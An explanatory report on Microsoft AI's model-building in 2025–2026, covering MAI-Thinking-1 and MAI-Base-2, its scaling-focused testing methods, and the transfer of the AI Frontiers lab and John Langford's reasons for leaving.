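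Microsoft never bought Inflection. Press reports at the time said it paid about $650 million, with roughly $620 million for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive and turned to business customers. Britain's competition authority decided that hiring nearly the whole team and licensing Inflection's models amounted to a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection had been such a small competitor.

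At first Microsoft AI mainly ran consumer products, including the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. The language models behind Copilot came from OpenAI.

### How the OpenAI agreement changed

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and had the right to use its models. In return, the contract kept Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work) on its own. Suleyman has said the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train.

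Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft could now pursue general intelligence alone or with other partners, and it kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. It also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion. OpenAI became freer to buy compute from Microsoft's competitors, though it committed to spending another $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), Suleyman called this a "best-of-both environment" because Microsoft could build its own models and still work closely with OpenAI.

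In November 2025, Suleyman set up the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Suleyman calls his version "humanist superintelligence", which *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) defines as advanced systems that serve people, remain tools and stay under human control.

The team released its first commercial models in April 2026, during its first year. They transcribed speech, generated voices and made images. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* describes the team's purpose as "AI self-sufficiency". In June, Suleyman stated the goal more ambitiously, saying in an interview quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* that Microsoft had to be able to "train our own models at the absolute frontier", though he expected the company to remain OpenAI's partner.

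Suleyman's job narrowed as the team grew. In March 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot for both consumers and businesses, which left Suleyman to concentrate on models. Suleyman said he had been planning the change for nine months. He remained head of Microsoft AI, and Farhadi came to lead the Superintelligence team.

### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Thinking-1

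Microsoft AI had released its first large language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, shortly before the new agreement. Microsoft trained the mixture-of-experts model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and tried it in some of Copilot's text features. It ranked 13th when it entered LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of anonymous models.

Microsoft AI's next model was much better. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report, describes a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of which are active for each token. Its base model, MAI-Base-1, was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens using about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2,900 times as many as training a standard billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens.

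After pretraining, Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* reports that the practice material included more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and over 160,000 programming questions.

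MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software. Microsoft AI described it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model, across many benchmarks. It also reported that people slightly or clearly preferred the model's answers in blind comparisons. The model was strong for its size, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger ones.

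Microsoft AI announced it in June along with six other models. One of them, MAI-Code-1-Flash, has 5 billion active parameters and went into GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The new transcription model went into Teams, GitHub, Copilot and Microsoft's call center software, according to *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*.

### MAI-Base-2 and the comparison with OpenAI

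On October 15, 2026, Microsoft AI announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. Pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

That is about 608,000 chip-days. Microsoft AI hasn't stated how long MAI-Base-1 took to pretrain, but the run lost 51 hours, about 10% of its length, to failures and slowdowns, so it must have lasted about three weeks. MAI-Base-2 therefore used roughly 3.5 times as much chip time as MAI-Base-1. AI Frontiers had trained the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 in about 128 chip-days on similar chips, although it started from a finished model.

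On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models. The tests measured how well each model predicts patterns in data. They don't show which would make the better product, because that also depends on later training, which MAI-Base-2 was still undergoing.

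Suleyman was more careful in public. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies report how well their models predict a shared set of text, with lower scores being better. In *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, Faisal (2026) reports that Suleyman replied the same day that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by then, so Microsoft had probably caught up with the previous generation.

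Microsoft AI also announced that, to reach the same quality, MAI-Base-2 needed 4 to 12 times less pretraining compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which Microsoft AI considered the best open base model. Suleyman gave employees only the upper figure. Even a factor of four would be a large gain, and it must have come from better methods, data or engineering.

On November 17, Microsoft AI released seven more models. They included MAI Code 2, which gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) says contributes directly to GitHub Copilot, and others for computer security, images and live conversation. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) mostly emphasizes their value for money. MAI Code 2, for example, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash went further and beat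 OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 model on one security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost. MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model in the division's catalog.

The table covers the main language models. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Training | Reported position | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview (August 2025) | – | About 15,000 H100s | 13th on LMArena | Some text features in Copilot |
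| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 33.55 trillion tokens on 8,000 GB200s | Competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preview in Foundry |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash (June 2026) | 5 billion / – | – | Comparable to Anthropic's small Haiku model | GitHub Copilot and the VS Code editor |
| MAI-Base-2 (October 2026) | 80 billion / 2.8 trillion | 38 days on 16,000 GB200s | Close to the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol | Still in training |
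| MAI Code 2 (November 2026) | – | – | 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality | GitHub Copilot |

### How Microsoft AI decides on a new method

The June technical report is the best evidence of how the division works. Microsoft AI calls its pretraining method "a simple scaling approach" and its whole organization a "hill-climbing machine", meaning a process that keeps improving models through many small, measured steps. Its architecture is an ordinary transformer with improvements that other companies had mostly published already. For example, it followed Google's Gemma 3 in limiting five of every six attention layers to the previous 512 tokens, which saves a lot of computation on long texts.

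Microsoft AI does test changes to the architecture, and its procedure deals with the problem that worried Langford in 2023, of finding a baseline that other people will believe. Its researchers write that the apparent benefits of new ideas often shrink as compute grows. They therefore train a "ladder" of models, from 365 million active parameters upward, with and without each change. To the baseline models they fit the curve

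L = AC^(−α) + E

where L is the error, C is the training cost, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how quickly the error falls. They then find the cost at which the baseline would match the new model's error and divide it by what the new model actually cost. The result is the efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = (A / (L_new − E))^(1/α) / C_new

Suppose E is 1.5 and α is 0.1, and that with the same compute the baseline reaches an error of 1.90 and the new model 1.89. The gain is (0.40 / 0.39)¹⁰, or about 1.29, so the baseline would need 29% more compute to catch up. When α is small, even a 0.01 difference in error can correspond to a large difference in compute, which is why researchers care about differences as small as those between Muon and Dion3.

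Microsoft AI measures the gain in time as well as in operations. MAI-Base-1 alternates ordinary layers with layers that contain 512 subnetworks, or experts. One alternative had experts in every layer, including one expert that every token used. To reach the same quality, it needed slightly fewer operations (a gain of 1.03) but took about 22% longer to train (a gain in time of 0.82). Microsoft AI kept the alternating layout.

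If a change passes, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Training the ladder's six smaller sizes, up to 6.1 billion active parameters, on 100 tokens per active parameter would take about 3.8 × 10²² operations. That is about 16 times as many as the billion-parameter run described earlier and would be a major expense for a small lab, but it is only about 0.5% of the operations used to train MAI-Base-1.

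The procedure is well suited to changes that immediately lower error, but less so to one like Next Latent, which speeds up generation but slightly raises next-token error. Microsoft AI hasn't published a test of Next Latent or latent feedback, so nobody outside the company knows how either would do on its ladder.

### Only human data

Microsoft AI is also firm about its training data. It pretrained MAI-Base-1 without any text written by language models and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It also refuses to train on the answers of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Its researchers argue that abilities a model learns by imitation are harder to steer and less robust over a long course of further training. Suleyman also presents the policy as a commercial advantage, because customers can find out where the data came from.

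Choosing the data takes a lot of experimentation. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, an outside summary of the report's work on data, the researchers would make one source half of a model's training text, train the model from scratch and see what it got better at. They compared 183 models to find a good balance between web pages, code and other text.

AI Frontiers did almost the opposite, training both Orca-3 and Fara on examples produced by stronger models. That was sensible for a small lab with little compute, but Microsoft AI's rules would have excluded such data from MAI-Thinking-1's training.

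### What its leaders expect from scale

Suleyman expects the compute for training the most advanced models to grow a thousandfold in three years, and he links this growth to more advanced capabilities. In June he promised to increase the division's own compute rapidly over the next year. He attributes the division's progress to repeated cycles of "more compute, better data, and sharper evaluation".

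These statements give less attention to new methods. Suleyman writes that his staff built every component themselves, "from architecture to training pipeline to post-training", and that they work in small teams with short-term, falsifiable goals. The technical report describes plans to add more kinds of data, such as images and sound, increase scale and refine capabilities, but doesn't mention a search for a successor to the transformer.

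Suleyman has also expressed doubts about where this leads. In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*).

### Spending, partners and the turn to agents

Microsoft spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Much of that went into data centers for Azure's customers, including OpenAI, so the total is a poor guide to how much compute Suleyman's researchers had. Microsoft was also designing models and chips together. MAI-Thinking-1 produces about 1.4 times as much text for the same power on Maia 200, Microsoft's own chip, as on Nvidia's GB200, according to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026).

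The financial reason for this is that when Copilot uses another company's model, part of the revenue goes to that company. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in July that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity", Ehsan reports. In June, Suleyman said that a version of a Microsoft AI model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient. Business customers can also have models tuned on records of their own work, and Microsoft is building a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, which will own it.

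Microsoft still relied heavily on its partners. In September 2026 it added three of OpenAI's GPT-6 models to Foundry, and *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) recommends the largest for the most demanding work. Anthropic had become the second important supplier. Microsoft began offering Claude in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in September 2025. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft's own models were strongest at frequent, well-defined jobs such as transcription and routine coding, where price matters most.

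Microsoft reorganized much of the company around agents in the same months. In July it started Microsoft Frontier company, a business with $2.5 billion and 6,000 experts, to install AI systems for large customers (Constantin, *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers*, 2026). Despite the similar name, it has no connection with AI Frontiers. On September 3, Microsoft announced that it would report its finances in two segments instead of three, the first named "Agents and Infra" (MediaPost, *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI*, 2026). It moved AI Frontiers to Microsoft AI at about the same time.

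### What Microsoft AI published

The division published less research than Microsoft Research, but some of it was substantial:

- In June 2025 it described MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing difficult medical cases.
- The June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 covers the model's architecture, data, training and safety tests in unusual detail for a commercial model.
- In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on how its models should behave, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).
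- In October 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) published a long post about pretraining MAI-Base-2.

MAI-DxO, the most scientific of these, has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks for errors. The panel then asks the patient a question, orders a test, or commits to a diagnosis. A second program holds the case record and reveals only what the panel requests, so the panel has to choose which information to gather.

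MAI-DxO worked best with OpenAI's o3 model and solved up to 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experienced physicians solved 20%, but the researchers didn't let them look anything up. All the cases were simulations, so the results don't show how the system would do with patients who forget things or describe them badly.

Like AutoGen and Magentic-One, MAI-DxO gets better results by organizing a model's work, without changing how the model is trained. Microsoft AI could do this kind of research on another company's model before it had a strong one of its own.

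## What changed in September 2026, and why did Langford leave?

Microsoft has not announced the exact day it moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI, but Langford puts it in early September 2026. On July 10, Microsoft Research's web page still described the lab as part of Microsoft Research. Foley's interview with Farhadi, published on August 27, covers his team's priorities in some detail but doesn't mention the fifty researchers who were about to join his division.

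It's also unclear who made the decision. Langford writes that he and his colleagues were "non-consensually reorged away", but he doesn't say who proposed or approved the move. A transfer between two organizations would normally need the agreement of both leaders, in this case Suleyman at Microsoft AI and Tsyganskiy at Microsoft Research, or an order from someone above them. Langford criticizes both organizations, so he seems to blame Microsoft Research for letting the lab go as well as Microsoft AI for what happened next. Stiffler reports that Tsyganskiy's predecessor, Lee, announced his departure in the same week as Ryan Roslansky, who oversaw LinkedIn and Office. Nothing public connects either departure with the lab.

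Microsoft's only known statement is its September 14 promise on the lab's page that the research would continue. EconoTimes reports no explanation for the move and quotes no Microsoft spokesperson, and the company doesn't seem to have answered Langford's post. It's unclear where in the division the lab was placed or whether its director reported to Farhadi.

Microsoft has said little, so other people have offered their own accounts. Two days after Langford's post, O'Shei (2026), in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, wrote that Microsoft had "dissolved" the group and was turning away from agent frameworks such as AutoGen. Langford made neither claim. His complaint was about new training methods, and Microsoft still listed AutoGen among the lab's projects after the move. O'Shei also states as fact that designs like the full-bandwidth transformer can halve costs, while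 Langford wrote only that they might.

Langford sees why the merger could look sensible, and writes that each organization was ahead of the other in some areas. He doesn't name them, but computer-use agents were probably one of the lab's strengths, and training very large models was clearly one of Microsoft AI's.

### Langford's reasons for leaving

The first reason Langford gives is the philosophy of Microsoft AI's leaders: "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research." He then concedes that scale has advantages, including returns that are easier to forecast.

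The curve that Microsoft AI fits to its baseline models illustrates that last concession. With the same invented values as before (E = 1.5, α = 0.1 and a current error of 1.90), doubling the compute should lower the error to 1.5 + 0.40 × 2^(−0.1), or about 1.87. A manager can use that estimate in a budget before spending anything, but has no such estimate for an optimizer that doesn't exist yet.

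Langford objects to dropping everything else to build large models, but not to building them. He calls this an "understandable failure mode" because people who have to balance two goals, such as innovation and size, are tempted to pursue one completely and forget the other. He thinks this is a mistake because research also has large returns, such as the possible saving from latent feedback. He also finds a scaling-only focus "not fun", which is a good reason for a researcher to leave but doesn't show whether Microsoft AI's strategy is right.

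The strategy would also have changed his daily work, since it puts most of the effort into data. That would have been a big change for the New York researchers but a much smaller one for the rest of the lab, where the AgentInstruct and Fara teams had spent years making training data.

Even they would have had to adapt, because Microsoft AI keeps model-written text out of pretraining and doesn't train on the output of other companies' models. But its catalog entry for MAI-Thinking-1 lists fine-tuning on "model-generated completions" as one of the stages after pretraining. The lab's methods could have been useful there if a Microsoft model wrote the examples.

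Langford's most personal complaint is that there was plenty of evidence Microsoft AI's leaders "just did not really want us", but he gives no examples. The evidence may have been refused requests for compute, or just the tone of meetings. It's also unclear who "us" is, since a division building products might have welcomed the agent researchers but had little use for the people working on optimizers. Microsoft kept the lab's name and director on its page, but it could have done that while ignoring some of the staff.

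For the argument about research, Langford's most important complaint is that he "could not get innovation into use (or even seriously considered)" at Microsoft AI. Not using an innovation is much easier to excuse than not seriously considering it. He was there for about nine weeks at most. When he arrived, Microsoft AI had already fixed the design of MAI-Base-2 and was either still pretraining it or had only just finished. Few managers would change the optimizer in the middle of a run on 16,000 chips. Latent feedback is a partial exception, because a company can add it late in training, but nobody had publicly tried it on a model anywhere near 2.8 trillion parameters.

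The evidence was also very new. In early September, the papers on Dion3 and the full-bandwidth transformer were weeks old. ByteDance's results, which Langford relies on for his claim about cost, came out less than two weeks before his post. So for most of his time at Microsoft AI, the evidence for latent feedback came mainly from models with a billion parameters.

A refusal even to consider the new methods is harder to excuse, because Microsoft AI had a standard procedure for testing them and more than enough chips to use it. At the average speed of the MAI-Base-1 run, 1,000 of the division's chips could train the six smaller sizes on its ladder in about 22 hours. Two or three days is more realistic, because small models use chips less efficiently and latent feedback needs extra passes. The engineers' time would be a bigger constraint than the chips, since testing latent feedback would mean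 changing the training code, and adopting it would also mean changing the software that runs the finished model.

Microsoft AI's method of testing base models might also have worked against latent feedback. It measures their next-token error, with coding counting for half of the total score, and always gives the model the correct preceding text. These tests take little compute and are less sensitive to formatting than question-and-answer tests. But a full-bandwidth transformer gets no feedback when it reads text in the usual single pass, so Microsoft AI would have had to add passes to its tests to see any benefit. The clearest gains at Microsoft Research also appeared when models wrote their own answers after instruction tuning, a later stage than these tests cover.

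So Microsoft AI could have turned down latent feedback without being hostile to research. Dion3 is a better test of Langford's complaint because it doesn't change the model's design, is meant to reduce the error per unit of compute, and already had public code. Neither side has said whether Microsoft AI tried Dion3, but if it refused to, Langford's description of the division is probably fair.

### Why he didn't return to Microsoft Research

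Langford discussed returning to Microsoft Research with people there. He doesn't say that anyone turned him down, so he may well have had the option. He gives two reasons for deciding not to return.

One reason is that he isn't comfortable at a company where his research has "no path to real use". He reasons that if he couldn't get new methods considered from inside the division that trains Microsoft's models, he would have even less chance from outside it. This seems right for his kind of research. Someone who builds an agent framework at Microsoft Research can take it to any product team, but a new pretraining method is useful only to people who pretrain models, and at Microsoft those people were increasingly in Microsoft AI.

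Hosn had wanted the lab to work closely with the teams that would use its results, and Microsoft AI was the obvious partner for the New York researchers. The transfer moved them there, but by Langford's account they lacked a manager who was interested.

His other reason concerns what he calls the "basic deal" at Microsoft Research, "do good work and good things happen". He thinks AI Frontiers did good work and that Microsoft moved it away anyway. He wouldn't be surprised to see this happen to others until the leaders of Microsoft Research develop the will to organize effectively. He had the same worry in 2023, when he helped set up the lab.

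One transfer is weak evidence that the deal has broken down. Langford names no other group that Microsoft treated this way, and someone there may have thought joining the division with most of the compute was a reward. Still, a researcher who has just lost his lab at Microsoft has good reason to be wary of building another one there. The lab had also published its work and released much of its code, and on its July page it promised more of both. The prospects for this were worse at Microsoft AI. Farhadi told Foley that he was still a big advocate of open source and didn't rule out releasing something, but Foley found no sign of near-term plans to do so.

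### How well his description fits Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 supports much of what Langford writes. It lists "simplicity is sustainable" among the company's three design principles. It calls careful work on data quality "paramount", both for pretraining and for the model's later ability to reason. The report has about two pages on the model's architecture and nine on processing and choosing the pretraining data, with more about data in an appendix.

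According to the same document, Microsoft AI trained some of its own tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, and found that they improved its models somewhat. It still used one of OpenAI's because that worked more easily with its existing tools. This was reasonable, and the gain may have been tiny. But if the division passes up a known improvement to avoid changing its tools, it would probably want a strong case for a design like the full-bandwidth transformer, which would require many more changes.

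Suleyman's public statements also fit this account. In a June 2026 interview, *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, he summarized his work since the new OpenAI agreement as hiring a team and "building clusters of sufficient scale to train frontier models". He had sounded more interested in research in November 2025, when he told Fortune (2025) that the most important part of the effort was a culture focused on "developing the absolute frontier [of AI research]". However, Fortune added the words in brackets, and Suleyman may have meant the frontier of what AI can do, which a company can reach by scaling.

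"Aggressively not research" is nevertheless an exaggeration if research includes careful experiments on how to build a model. To test whether more experts would improve its models, Microsoft AI trained families of models with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts, using eight per token in each case. The models with 256 experts would have needed about 19% more compute to match those with 512, and about 35% more to match those with 1,024. Microsoft AI chose 512 as a compromise between quality and efficiency and left further tests for later.

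Both gains are larger than the roughly 12% implied by December's outside test of the full-bandwidth transformer, and that figure doesn't account for the compute its extra passes use. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and tests, but it suggests Microsoft AI was finding worthwhile improvements with less ambitious experiments than Langford's.

It's debatable whether such an experiment counts as research in Langford's sense. Adding experts raises a model's total number of parameters while the computation for each token stays about the same, so one could fairly call it a change of architecture or another way of scaling. Most of Microsoft AI's other tests were also of ideas that others had already published, such as leaving out word-order information in some of the attention layers. The division was good at finding out which known ideas work at scale, but Langford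 wanted to come up with new ones. If that's what he means by research, his description is much closer to the truth.

He also leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes up about 23 pages of the technical report, far more than data or architecture. Microsoft AI had to work out how to keep a model improving over thousands of training steps. That is different from making the model bigger, although the division does describe steady returns to more training. In its catalog, Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1 focuses on efficient reasoning and the skills an agent needs, "rather than a change in architecture or scale".

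His phrase "ex-Inflection leadership" is accurate for Suleyman and Simonyan, but not for Farhadi, who led the team that built the models. Farhadi joined in the spring of 2026 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and was also a professor at the University of Washington. According to Particle.news' *Microsoft Hires Ai2's Ali Farhadi and UW Researchers for Suleyman's Superintelligence Team*, Microsoft also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who studies language processing, and Ranjay Krishna, who works on models that combine text with images and other media. These hires suggest that the division wasn't aggressively against research, though companies sometimes hire researchers to build products.

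Days before the transfer, Farhadi told Foley that companies would now compete more on cost, reliability, specialization and deployment than on building ever larger models. For a lot of business work, he prefers a narrower model to a bigger one. If a company can get the same quality at a fraction of the cost, he said, "it's just a no-brainer".

Langford was offering almost exactly that. If latent feedback could make a model as good as one twice its size, Farhadi should have been very interested. Perhaps he doubted the evidence, which would have been reasonable in September, or perhaps he never looked at it. He told Foley that his team had "a long list of things that we believe we should be doing", and that it put off much of the list to concentrate on its main mission, building high-quality models. A researcher's unproven method could easily end up among the postponed work, and he could conclude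 that nobody cared about research, because the effect on him would be much the same.

The most likely explanation is that Microsoft AI did research that served the next model, with short deadlines and strict tests, and tolerated little else. This would reconcile the division's published work with the account of Langford, who saw the effect on his own projects and described it as a philosophy opposed to research.

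Outsiders have little more evidence to go on. Microsoft AI published its technical report three months before the transfer, so the report describes the division before Langford arrived, and companies rarely publish unfinished or abandoned research. Suleyman wouldn't tell Fortune how many chips his team had, so outsiders can't calculate what share went to experiments. Langford saw the division from the inside, but only briefly, and it was much larger than his own group, so he may have missed some exploratory research. He was also writing after he had left, about people who had turned down his ideas. Microsoft AI could settle part of the argument by publishing how Dion3 or latent feedback performed on its ladder, as it has already done for several other methods.

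## Who else left, and what became of the lab and its projects?

Langford writes that every other member of the founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He probably means that they have also left or decided to leave, since he has just said that he left and that many people elsewhere value research. But "seems" suggests he was partly guessing, and he gives no names, dates or new employers.

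It's unclear whether Kamar still runs the lab. She was running it by January 2024, three months after it started, so a list of its founding leaders would almost certainly include her. Microsoft still listed her as director on its September 14 page, which EconoTimes cited in mid-November, but Microsoft wrote that page more than seven weeks before Langford's post, so she could have resigned in between. Her title of corporate vice president doesn't show whether she left, because Microsoft Research was already using it in July, before the transfer.

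Awadallah and Amershi, who may also have been founding leaders, were on the lab's team on July 10, as was Hosn. If any of them had left by the time Langford wrote, they did so within about four months of that date.

Langford is probably broadly right. He had worked with these people for three years, and about fifty colleagues could have contradicted him. But his sentence is weak evidence that the founders left together over scaling, because it could also cover a founder who had already left for other reasons, or one who disliked Microsoft AI and was still working there while looking for another job.

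### Departures before the transfer

On July 10, Microsoft Research listed 53 people on the team and five alumni: Rajan Chari, Victor Dibia, Dylan Foster, Andrey Kolobov and Paul Mineiro. An alumnus of the lab may still work elsewhere at Microsoft.

The list of alumni was far from complete. The web page's code includes a saved display order for people's names, and about 30 of those people were listed as neither staff nor alumni. Microsoft Research had probably shown them as staff at some point and later removed them. If so, about 34 people had left the lab in less than three years, not counting interns and contractors, and 50 remained. That is a lot of turnover, although companies were competing to hire AI researchers in those years.

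Two of the best-known departures were in 2024. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the early work on Phi, went to OpenAI. Chi Wang, one of AutoGen's creators, went to Google DeepMind. He and Qingyun Wu, the first author of the AutoGen paper, then continued a separate version of the software called AG2. These two departures could not have been related to a reorganization two years later.

The table shows whether the first two authors of each of the lab's main papers were on its team in July 2026.

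| Project | First two authors | On the team in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (2023) | Wu, Bansal | Bansal |
| AgentInstruct (2024) | Mitra, Del Corro | Neither |
| Magentic-One (2024) | Fourney, Bansal | Both |
| Dion (2025) | Ahn, Xu | Neither |
| Next Latent (2025) | Teoh, Tomar | Neither |
| Memento (2026) | Kontonis, Zeng | Zeng |
| Fara-1.5 (2026) | Awadallah, Gupta | Awadallah |
| Dion3 (2026) | Amsel, Zhang | Neither |
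| Full-bandwidth transformer (2026) | Wang, Cai | Neither |

The first two names are a rough guide, since the Fara-1.5 paper lists its authors alphabetically. Thirteen of its 15 authors were on the team in July, so the agent researchers were evidently a fairly stable group. In June 2026 they also released SentinelBench, a benchmark for agents that monitor something over a long period, and seven of its eight authors were on the July team.

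The work on training methods depended much more on people who had left or were only visiting. Kwangjun Ahn, the first author of the Dion and Dion2 papers, and Manan Tomar, the second author of Next Latent, were no longer on the team in July. Foster and Alex Lamb, who had helped Langford with his blog post about the room remaining for new methods in AI, had also left the team.

Five other people from Microsoft co-authored the full-bandwidth transformer paper with Langford and the two interns. But this part of the lab had already lost several experienced people before Microsoft AI took it over. The New York group was therefore only partly intact when it was transferred, though Langford's post could give the impression that the transfer broke it up.

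### The end of the internships

Langford doesn't say who decided that his remaining colleagues would have no interns in the coming year. Microsoft AI may have refused to pay for interns, or the people who would have supervised them may also have left.

The loss is larger than it sounds because the first author of each of the three projects Langford uses to illustrate the New York research seems to have been an intern. Teoh and Wang were interns, and Noah Amsel, Dion3's first author, had the kind of account name Microsoft gives interns.

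Interns suit this kind of research because a doctoral student can spend several months on an idea that will probably fail, without a product team waiting for the result, and can write a paper if it works. The permanent staff supply the computing, the code and the experience. To continue the research without interns, Microsoft AI would have to assign its own engineers, who would otherwise be working on the next model.

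Agent research will lose people too. Microsoft Research's *Career opportunities*, a listing from before the transfer, included openings at the lab for several senior researchers, a research engineer, and research interns to work on agents. One advertisement still used the old mission statement about capabilities, efficiency and safety. The lab was trying to grow only months before Microsoft moved it. It's unclear what happened to those openings.

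### Where Langford and his staff went

Langford's post doesn't name a new employer. He writes that he is fortunate because many other people can see the value of research, which suggests that he had offers, or at least expected some. He could work on new training methods at another company, a university or a startup, but a university would have trouble providing the compute. He can imagine Microsoft becoming attractive for research again if the people in control develop "a little bit more wisdom".

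Langford says that before leaving he "situated my folks as best I could", which probably means that he found positions for the people who reported to him. He doesn't say where. Some may have gone back to Microsoft Research, which he decided against doing, and others may have joined different teams in Microsoft AI or left the company. "As best I could" suggests that he wasn't happy with all of the results.

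For the research, where these people end up matters more than whether the lab keeps its name. Their methods are public, so a new employer could let them continue almost at once. If Microsoft AI has scattered them among teams that prepare data or run evaluations, the research will probably stop, even though they all still work at Microsoft.

### New leadership at Microsoft Research

Earlier in 2026, Tsyganskiy had taken over Microsoft Research from Lee while remaining Microsoft's global chief information security officer, a job he had held since 2023, according to GeekWire. He wrote at the time that foundational research was essential to Microsoft's success, and that turning its results into "real-world impact" was equally important.

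That is close to what Langford wanted, which makes the loss of AI Frontiers harder to understand. Tsyganskiy may have seen the move to Microsoft AI as the best way to get the lab's research into use. Or he may have had little time to defend the lab, since he was also responsible for the security of the whole company. Langford doesn't name anyone in his criticism of Microsoft Research's leadership. It seems to apply to Tsyganskiy, who was in charge when the lab moved, but Lee led the organization for most of the lab's existence.

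Stiffler reported Lee's departure from Microsoft on October 1, about a month after the transfer. Lee told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he had raced karts when he was young and had always wanted to be a racer, an explanation unrelated to AI Frontiers. He expected to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI under a one-year contract, with an option for a second year. His work would include physics problems for the car and predictive models based on the team's data.

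Lee had spent 16 years at Microsoft. Herrera describes Lee's exit as part of a wave of departures in 2026, as Nadella focused the company on business customers and cloud computing. Others who left included Frank X. Shaw, the head of communications, and Phil Spencer, who ran the games business. Such a varied group probably left for many reasons, so we can't infer much from the wave about how Microsoft treats its researchers.

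### Is the lab over?

The group that Langford helped organize in 2023 is probably over. He has left, he believes the other founding leaders have reached the same point, and many early researchers left before the transfer. The group is also no longer part of Microsoft Research.

The lab may well still exist as a unit of Microsoft AI. Microsoft promised in September that its work would continue, and nearly all the people behind Fara were on the team in July. But this evidence is old. The September page also named AutoGen and Fara, but that is not a clear sign of continuing work, because Microsoft Research had already listed both under "Past work" in July. The July page wasn't very carefully maintained either, since its button for Fara led to the announcement of Phi-4.

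By the end of November, the old web address for AI Frontiers led to the Microsoft Research home page. Microsoft may simply have retired the lab's page because the lab now belonged to a different organization, though a technical fault could have had the same effect.

Not all of the projects depend on the lab. Around the time of the transfer, Microsoft was still inviting developers to try Fara-1.5 on *Foundry Labs*, its showcase for early-stage AI experiments, where the model appeared alongside an image model from Microsoft AI. Microsoft can keep offering a finished model like this for a long time without improving it.

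AutoGen is poor evidence of the lab's condition, because Microsoft had a successor to it long before the transfer. Dion3's code is public, so the project could continue without Microsoft. But an optimizer needs maintenance as chips and training software change, and volunteers are more likely to do that work if a large company uses the optimizer.

New papers will also be a misleading sign for a while, because a paper with the lab's name on it in late 2026 could easily describe research from the spring. Memento appeared at a conference in October 2026, after the transfer, but the lab had released it in April.

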